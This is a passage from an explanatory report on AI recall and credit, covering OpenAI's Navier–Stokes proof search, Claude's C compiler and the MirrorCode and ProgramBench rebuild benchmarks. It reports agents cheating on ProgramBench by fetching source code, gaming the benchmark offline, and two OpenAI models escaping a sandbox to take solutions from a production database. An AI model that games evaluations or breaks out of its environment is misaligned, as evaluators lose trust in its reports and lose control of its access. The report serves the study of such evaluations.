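Private drafts could have reached the model in two ways. Staff or agents could have opened the sessions, though OpenAI denies that they did. Or an earlier round of training could have included the sessions, and the model might then have used an idea from them without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI said in its announcement that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

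The company was firmer a day later, saying it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes the Euler breakthrough of August 15, so if the statement is right, it rules out the most obvious leak from Buckmaster's prompts. The statement doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts or earlier drafts from the project, which had run for most of a year.

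Thom has raised a similar question about the soficity proof. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT, and Astra took the same route as he had, although most researchers favoured another. An OpenAI researcher told him that his chats had neither entered the training data nor been available to the system, but Thom came to regard that answer as too broad. He had switched off the setting that allows training on his chats on June 29, about a month before the announcement, but this did not affect earlier chats. Again, public material could explain the overlap, because the 2019 paper that Thom co-wrote already contained some of the ideas. He does not claim to have proof that his chats were used.

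Even if the model had learned everything in Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, it would not have had a finished solution. The pair had proved blowup for the Euler equations and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Going from these results to the full Navier–Stokes equations was still a major step, and the model took it. A leak would change the size of that step and who deserves credit for the ideas before it.

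TNW lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs could show which papers the agents opened, but not what the model had learned in training. To test that, OpenAI would have to repeat the search with a model that had never trained on the sessions. Each attempt would cost several million dollars, so OpenAI could hardly run enough of them to tell a real difference from luck.

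Later results are no easier to trace. In November, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge and Buckmaster had made heavy use of AI to prove blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations, a problem that OpenAI's agents had already solved in September. By then both groups had published proofs, so either group's models could have learned from the other's proofs.

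## Claude's C compiler

Engineering claims lead to similar disputes. The best known is about the C compiler that Claude wrote in early 2026. Outsiders can examine this case more closely than OpenAI's proof search because Anthropic published the compiler's source code and change history.

### Anthropic's account

On February 5, 2026, Carlini announced that sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler, now known as CCC. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in usage fees, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. CCC could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

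Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" and added that Claude "did not have internet access at any point during its development". Claude's training data almost certainly included GCC and LLVM, so the compiler was not a clean-room implementation in the usual sense. The claim about internet access is narrower, and the critics quoted below don't dispute it.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. These models had very probably trained on GCC and LLVM too, so exposure to existing compilers can't by itself explain why Opus 4.6 succeeded. Better recall might be part of the explanation, since the larger Olmo 3 model reproduced more of its training functions than the smaller one. Carlini may also have improved the tests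 between attempts.

### What Claude had to work with

Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that used no outside libraries, was compatible with GCC and could support several types of processor. He also asked for static single assignment (SSA), an internal form of the program in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes many optimizations easier. His instructions did not explain how to build any of this.

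Carlini put most effort into the agents' environment, finding test suites, writing build scripts for open-source programs and adding tests after noticing mistakes. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini set up a system to test every change. A short script restarted Claude whenever a session ended. Agents claimed tasks by writing small text files to avoid duplicating work. Some agents had special roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

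The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, states that a human wrote tests but never debugged the code together with Claude. A critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) objects that an engineer still had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around obstacles. The two descriptions are compatible, because Claude wrote the code while a skilled person kept deciding what to test it on.

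The agents could also check their work against GCC. This mattered most for Linux, because all sixteen agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, an agent could move some of the files back to GCC and try again. With one faulty file among a thousand, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten tries. This procedure shows an agent which files its own compiler gets wrong, without revealing any of GCC's source code. An agent with GCC installed can also use it to print the assembly code for any C program, though Carlini doesn't say whether Claude did so.

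The agents may have had the source code of other compilers. In a Hacker News discussion that beardyw started, a user called fuhsnn reported that the working directory contained several C compilers, including a small one called chibicc, and GNU binutils, which includes an assembler and a linker, all as test programs for CCC to compile. The README partly supports this, since it lists TCC, another small C compiler, among the programs that CCC can build. Carlini had ruled out only internet access, although antirez praised the experiment for denying the agents any other compiler's source code.

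### What the compiler could and couldn't do

When Carlini announced CCC, it could not generate usable 16-bit code, which Linux needs to start on x86 processors. Claude's attempt came to more than 60 KB, well over Linux's limit of 32 KB, so CCC called GCC for this step. CCC's own assembler and linker were also unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration. Even with every optimization on, CCC produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

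The README describes a working assembler and linker for every processor type CCC targets, and reports that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests. It also calls CCC a drop-in replacement for GCC, which Carlini had said it was not. Tests by outsiders are better evidence than the README, because Claude wrote all but one paragraph of it, and in that paragraph a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

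Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, tried CCC on examples from his book about the C standard. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, he writes that it handled complex numbers and difficult rules about the scope of names, but failed to report many errors that the standard requires a compiler to report. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole structures (groups of variables) and repeated declarations of the same name.

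Jones attributes this to Claude having learned from published code, which compiles and therefore contains no such errors. The project's integration tests would explain this equally well. According to the README, they consist of a C program and its expected output, so a compiler that wrongly accepts invalid programs can still pass them. Jones also found code for a standard optimization that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but the machine code for a few test programs showed that CCC didn't perform it.

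Lattner saw similar signs that Claude had aimed to pass the tests, and concluded that CCC would not generalize well beyond them. Randomly generated programs are a good way to check this, because Claude can't have seen them. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen, started from a report that CCC had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr used YARPGen to find bugs, cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair CCC. After 11 fixes, CCC compiled about 200,000 new programs from each tool without producing wrong code, so its true failure rate for such programs is probably below 1 in 67,000.

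Regehr concludes that CCC was only a modest number of changes away from seeming correct on this part of C, when it could easily have been hopelessly specialized for its original tests. This doesn't contradict Jones, because the random programs were all valid. Codex, which had also trained on plenty of C compilers, deserves some of the credit.

### Translation or new code

Lattner bases his view that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC largely on CCC's design. Its internal code has an instruction called GetElementPtr, which calculates the address of an item inside an array or structure, and a step called Mem2Reg, which moves variables out of memory. Both names come from LLVM. The first major commit also laid out the basic architecture all at once, so Claude apparently began with the design in mind. Lattner compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate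 team. He still calls it a milestone, because Claude kept a large system coherent.

One critic on social media asked whether Anthropic had spent $20,000 to produce code that was already in the training data, according to InfoQ.

The LLVM names are strong evidence that Claude learned about LLVM, but weaker evidence that it translated LLVM's code, because manuals, tutorials and research papers use the same names. Lattner's review doesn't compare passages of CCC with the code they supposedly came from.

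CCC's bugs are evidence against a close translation, at least in the front end, which reads C and applies the language's rules. CCC accepted arithmetic on whole structures, which GCC and Clang, LLVM's C front end, both reject. A faithful translation of either would reject it too. The other bugs Regehr found were mostly basic mistakes in handling integers. For example, negating 8 as an unsigned 32-bit number should give 4,294,967,288, but CCC could treat the result as an ordinary −8. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, and it found perhaps one or two in Clang, when Clang was very new. Errors this basic fit better with Claude remembering the general method and filling in the details itself, though it could have mistranslated correct code.

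The source could also have been chibicc, a smaller compiler. According to fuhsnn, CCC behaves like chibicc in about 30 edge cases. Such shared quirks can point to a common source, but the comment doesn't give the total number of cases tried. If two independent compilers agreed on half of all edge cases, they would have about a one in a billion chance of matching in 30 cases out of 30, but would be expected to match in 30 out of 60. The matches may also not be independent of each other, since one missing check can cause many of them.

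Jones first thought Claude must have copied the code because it was so well organized, but searches for some of its comments found no matches. Hebisch (2026), in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, a reply on the newsgroup comp.compilers, points out that this proves little, because mechanical changes, such as moving code into or out of functions, can disguise a copy. Hebisch thinks the first version's lexer, the part that splits C code into tokens, could have come from a textbook, but he would not expect originality at that stage because there are a limited number of sensible ways to organize a compiler.

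The compiler's history of changes is good evidence that Claude did not recall a whole program in one piece. Hebisch puts the first version at only about 4,000 lines, so most of the compiler came later, in small steps with many bugs and repairs. antirez saw the same pattern when he had Claude write an emulator of the Z80 processor, and took it as a sign that the model was not unpacking a stored program. However, translating GCC one function at a time would also leave a history of small steps and repairs.

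The compiler's comments offer another small clue. Jones found few comments in the parts that read C and generate machine code, but many detailed ones in the stages between. Books and papers cover these middle stages much better than the other parts. He guesses that the human team supplied this material in its prompts, but Carlini's account contradicts that. The same pattern would also appear if Claude had learned the middle stages from the literature during training.

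Lattner mentions reports that CCC's standard headers and utility code strongly resemble existing versions. Headers declare the functions a program can use, and some of CCC's cover special processor instructions. Most names and types in such files have to match for compatibility, so two independent versions would look alike. Shared comments, or the same arbitrary order of functions, would be better evidence of copying.

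### The case for the defence

In the Hacker News discussion, the user logicprog argues that Claude can't have translated its sources directly because most C compilers are written in C, while Rust's strict rules about memory require a different architecture. In logicprog's view, Claude resembles someone who has taken courses on compilers and then writes one.

A different structure rules out line-by-line copying, but agents can restructure a program while translating it. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang et al., 2026) describes agents that reimplemented 13 modules of MESA, a Fortran astrophysics program, in Rust. The work took 33 hours and about $11 in model fees. On six test workloads, the results matched the original to within a few parts in a billion. These agents could read the Fortran code as they worked, which is much easier than translating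 from memory.

antirez argues from what Claude failed to do. An assembler is a mechanical program with many public examples, so a model that mostly unpacks stored code should write one easily, yet Claude's didn't work properly. Carlini's explanation is less dramatic: the assembler and linker were the last parts that Claude started. If the README is right, Claude finished both later, possibly with the source of GNU binutils in its working directory. The early failure is therefore weak evidence about memory.

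The Z80 experiment is more relevant. Claude first collected documentation, and antirez then deleted that session so that no source code seen during the search could carry over. A new session wrote the emulator, 1,200 lines of C, in about half an hour, and it passed two demanding test programs. antirez then told fresh sessions of Claude and Codex that the code was probably stolen and had them compare it with the major existing emulators. He attributes the similarities they found to standard techniques or to the processor itself. This search was easier than one for CCC's sources because many emulators are also in C. But antirez didn't test whether the agents would have recognized a disguised copy, for example by giving them one.

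His broader claim that models don't spontaneously copy code in normal work now needs qualification. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests agents on building programs from specifications. In 13 of its 186 tasks, more than 75% of the 12-token runs in Claude Fable 5's code also occurred in the original program. Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.6, and the result doesn't show how often either model translates memorized code.

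### Given, recalled and worked out

The dispute is easier to handle if the project is divided into what Claude received, what it remembered and what it had to work out. The table gives a rough division, and its last two columns are inferences from the evidence above.

| Part | Given | Probably recalled | Probably worked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall design | SSA and support for several processors | The usual stages, with LLVM's concepts and names | How to organize them in Rust |
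| Rules of C | Test programs and GCC's results | Most of the rules | Corrections after failed tests |
| Machine code | GCC's assembler and linker at first | Instructions of each processor | Corrections after comparison with GCC |
| Large programs | Build scripts and the method for locating faults in Linux | Common extensions to C | Diagnosis of failures, and making the parts work together |

Processor instructions are the clearest case of recall. antirez criticized Carlini for not supplying the processor manuals, and Claude couldn't download them, so it must have learned most of the instructions in training. It could have learned some others from GCC's output and the test programs. Few people would count this recall against Claude, since a human compiler writer also knows the instructions already or looks them up.

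The amount of text Claude generated suggests that it also worked out a good deal for itself. It produced 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler, while a line of Rust takes perhaps ten. Nearly all the output was therefore something else, such as commands, discarded versions, tests and reasoning about bugs. Some of that effort could have gone into turning remembered code into working Rust, but merely copying a finished program would not take 140 times as much text as the program contains.

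Some admirers of Claude's C compiler (CCC) contrasted the two weeks Claude spent on it with the 37 years people had spent on GCC. Steven Sinofsky replied that GCC already worked in 1987 and then grew along with the language, the processors and the methods of optimization. Claude started with the published results of those decades, and CCC performs few of the optimizations that took up so much of that time.

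### Checks that remain to be done

Nobody appears to have published measurements comparing CCC's code with that of GCC, LLVM or a small C compiler such as chibicc. Lattner and Jones judged the code by reading it, and fuhsnn compared behaviour. Several checks could settle parts of the dispute.

| Open question | Check | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agents read other compilers' source code during the project? | Session logs | Anthropic |
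| Did Claude copy the headers? | String matching with the headers of GCC and Clang | Anyone |
| Does CCC share more quirks with chibicc than chance would explain? | The same edge cases on several unrelated compilers | Anyone |
| Did Claude translate particular functions? | Cross-language clone search, with independent compilers for comparison | Anyone, but current tools are weak |
| Could Claude have succeeded without learning from existing compilers? | A reference model trained without them | Anthropic, at great expense |

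CCC's headers are the easiest place to start because they are in C, like those of GCC and Clang, so ordinary string matching works without any translation. Comparing the Rust code requires a baseline, such as an unrelated compiler that uses the same published algorithm. If a function in CCC is no closer to LLVM's version than to that compiler's, the similarity is probably due to the algorithm.

Session logs would show what an agent opened while writing the code, which can't be determined by comparing finished programs. Carlini's script saved the output of each session to a file, so Anthropic had some record, though it may be incomplete. The chardet dispute was easier to examine because Blanchard published the session transcripts.

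Logs can also contain signs of recall. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, uses a language model to search transcripts for accurate, non-obvious details of the original code, excluding standard choices and anything the agent could have found in the supplied papers or data. A second check measures how much of the agent's code matches the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. The researchers treat the two results together as only a rough indication of recall. For CCC, the transcript search would be more useful than the code comparison because the suspected sources are in other programming languages.

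### Later compilers

Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and other models have since written C compilers for far less money. Huang and colleagues describe jcc, a compiler written in Rust by agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started without any compiler code. The agents produced 219,676 lines in about five days for $44.38 in model fees, roughly 1/450 of what CCC cost. jcc passed all 220 tests in one suite and 32 of 36 in another. It handled 61 of 100 Csmith programs at first and 93 after repairs. The other seven timed out with both jcc and Clang. The reported tests include the SQLite database but not Linux, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

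The specification for jcc prohibited direct translation of Clang or LLVM. The tests that Huang and colleagues report check how the compiler behaves, so they can't show whether the agents followed this rule. The rule also couldn't remove what the model had already learned.

Other agents have translated a compiler openly. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week port of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, to the language Lean. The researchers classified the messages between the human and the agents, which gives a partial record of who contributed what. In one case, an agent recommended small repairs to the part of the compiler that assigns variables to processor registers. The human instead proposed following CompCert's approach, and the agent supplied the algorithm and the details. The record doesn't show how much of the agent's contribution it worked out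 and how much it remembered. The researchers caution that counting messages doesn't measure how much each contribution mattered, since a single rare instruction can be decisive.

CCC is another possible source for jcc. It has been public since February, so training data collected after that could include a complete C compiler in Rust. If DeepSeek V4 Flash learned from CCC, the agents would not have needed to translate anything from C or C++, and comparing jcc only with Clang would miss the closest source.

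## Benchmarks that ask for whole programs to be rebuilt

Carlini's compiler project was a single demonstration, and outsiders had to work out afterwards what the agents had seen and what they might have remembered. An evaluator who expects reuse can settle some of this in advance by controlling what the agents see, keeping some tests secret and choosing many programs instead of one. Two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, take this approach. In both, an agent must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one without seeing the original source code.

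### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the 25 programs to be rebuilt include Unix utilities, interpreters, and cryptography and bioinformatics tools. The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. If function A from the first section were a target, the agent could enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and see 20, then enter 3 and see 0, and start to suspect that the function ignores odd numbers.

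A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, one of the developers, says he wanted a task that evaluators could make harder by choosing larger programs.

### What each safeguard rules out

If an agent could see every test, it could write a program that stores the right outputs instead of computing them, so Epoch AI hides some of the tests, 34% on average. The agent can't see the hidden tests while it works, but the model may have seen some of them in training, because the tests come partly from the original programs' own test suites, which are often public.

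An agent could also submit a short script that passes each input to the original program and returns the result. To prevent this, Epoch AI scores the code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. This also keeps the agent away from the scoring process. In a trial where Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Agents have no internet access, so they can't download the source code or any libraries. They may therefore have to write parts that the original developers took from elsewhere. A model that remembered only the program's own code would still have to write those parts. This safeguard works only if the sandbox is secure. In *Import AI 466*, Clark describes an incident with a different benchmark in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took the solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

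For the leaderboard, agents rebuild most programs once in Go and once in Ada, a language with much less public code. The Ada requirement makes word-for-word recall much less useful but, like other tests in unfamiliar languages, it doesn't stop an agent from translating code it remembers.

Finally, Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs that models had memorized them. The screen helps with interpreting the results but, unlike the other safeguards, doesn't restrict what an agent can do.

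### What the agents rebuilt

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Gotree is still technically unsolved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for dates. Epoch AI believes the task would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI, but Adamczewski has said that his time estimates for the benchmark are guesses with no data behind them.

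Clark reports that, across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The overall solve rates at launch in June were 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. One attempt at a large program cost $2,600.

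The Decoder also says that no model solved any of the large tasks, while Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if the pkl rebuild, like the gotree one, was nearly perfect but failed a few tests.

The leaderboard Epoch AI now updates covers only the 15 medium and large programs. Models get three attempts at each program in each language, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard's scores are not directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper, which covered all 25 programs and allowed only 1 billion tokens for most attempts.

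### Does recall explain the results?

Models have probably seen the source code of most targets, since the programs are open source. But they rebuilt several programs that passed the memorization screen, and failed to rebuild some for which the screen had found evidence of memorization. Epoch AI therefore concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out a contribution. It also expects the measured abilities to carry over to code that the models have never seen.

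A screen for recited source code will miss the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues studied, and probably also exposure to a translation. Passing the screen is therefore good evidence that the model can't recite the program, but weaker evidence that it has to work out the design for itself.

The second part would be stronger if the two groups of programs were equally difficult. Suppose that remembering a program raises a model's chance of rebuilding it from 60% to 90% if the program is simple, and from 5% to 20% if it is complicated. If all the simple programs are obscure and all the complicated ones are famous, models will rebuild 60% of the programs they don't remember and only 20% of those they do. Recall would then seem to hurt, even though it improved the models' chances on every program they remembered.

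Famous programs tend to be large, so size could explain some of the failures on memorized programs, but line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. By Clark's figures, pkl is almost four times as long as gotree, and agents did well on both. Clark lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table, so the count probably covers the much larger toolkit it belongs to. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, followed by a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

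The number of separate rules a program follows may matter more than its length, because a single mistake is enough to fail. If an agent has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,000 rules right, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. With 5,000 rules, the chance is under 1%. A model could therefore remember most of a program's design and still fail, so failure does not show that memory contributed little.

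MirrorCode's three private targets don't settle the question either, because any public source code for them could still be in a training corpus. A company's unpublished internal tool would better test Epoch AI's expectation about unseen code.

An evaluator could also change the logic of a whole program, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did with short coding tasks. For example, they could alter dozens of rules in gotree, update the documentation and tests to match, and compare a model's scores on the two versions. A much lower score on the altered version would suggest that the model relied on memory, provided the changes didn't make the task harder.

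### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic task on a larger scale. Its 200 targets include small command-line tools as well as the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. Agents with access to the source code produced the tests, taking about a fifth of them from the projects' existing test suites.

None of the nine models tested fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The table shows how the two benchmarks differed at release.

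| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests that the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limit for most attempts | 1 billion tokens | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Example of cost for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Best solve rate | 56% | 0% |

The researchers first tried allowing internet access and penalizing agents that cheated. Nine language-model judges reviewed each run, and a majority found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Most of these agents had looked up the source code, for example by cloning the project or installing it through a package manager. For these three models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks. In one case, they split five to four on whether an agent had cheated by reading the source of libraries that the original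 program used.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues then blocked all internet access. They also made the original program unreadable, removed any copies of it before scoring and deleted the project's history. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

None of this removes what a model learned in training, nor does telling the agent to work only from the program's behaviour even if it recognizes the program. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, nickcheng0921 (2026) ran a DeepSeek model four times on cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. In one run, the model put the original authors' names at the top of its code. This may be a sign of recall, but it would be good evidence only if the names didn't appear in the documentation or the program's output.

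### Rebuilding in another language

To test whether agents were reciting source code, ProgramBench required them to rebuild programs in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. If recitation had been the main way to score well, scores should have fallen for more of the models.

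But the experiment is a weak test even of recitation, because agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs. The new rule also raised Python's share of the runs from 36% to 51%. The GPT models may write better Python, and the Claude models may have lost points because they had to give up a language that suited the task.

Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original programs, and the median number of files was 3, compared with 15. These differences are evidence against line-by-line copying, but weaker evidence against borrowed algorithms. Some of the difference must come from features that the agents left out.

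### Hard tasks and unfair ones

A MirrorCode developer suspected that the ProgramBench team had failed to get the models' best performance, set unfair tasks, or both. Some evidence supports the first suspicion. Agents chose to stop in 98.1% of runs, so the time limit rarely mattered, but GPT 5.4 stopped after an average of just 16 model calls, at a cost of $0.33. An agent that can't see any tests has little way of knowing that its work is unfinished, whereas MirrorCode's agents can run the visible tests whenever they like.

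*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* supports the second suspicion with an example. The critique reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two subcommands, including `kfreq`, that the supplied documentation doesn't mention. This conflicts with the account of Yang, Lieret and colleagues, who say they audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented subcommands. They also consider any consistent behaviour fair to test, because an agent can run the original program any number of times, and they think deciding by hand which behaviour matters is too subjective.

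Such tests are a problem for measuring reuse as well as for fairness. An agent that had never seen seqtk would have to guess that `kfreq` exists before it could study what the command does, while a model that had memorized the source code would not have to guess. If a benchmark contains many tests like this, only models with some recall can get a perfect score, however well the others program.

John Yang, one of ProgramBench's developers, told Snorkel AI that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Models later solved most of that benchmark, so early failure is poor evidence that a task can't be done. But the comparison doesn't resolve the complaint about undocumented commands.

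Press (2026), another of the developers, argues that initial scores near zero show that models don't memorize the answers. The scores show that models could not reproduce complete, working copies of these programs from memory under test conditions, but they don't rule out partial recall, because a solution that fails one test in a thousand scores the same as one that fails them all.

The argument also applies only while scores stay near zero. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a 7% score for that model, which would be 14 of the 200 tasks. Scores for the earlier Claude Fable 5 need more caution because *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows that requests fell back to another model on every ProgramBench task. To interpret the 14 successes, an evaluator would need to know which programs the model rebuilt, how well known their source code is, and whether it could also rebuild altered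 versions.
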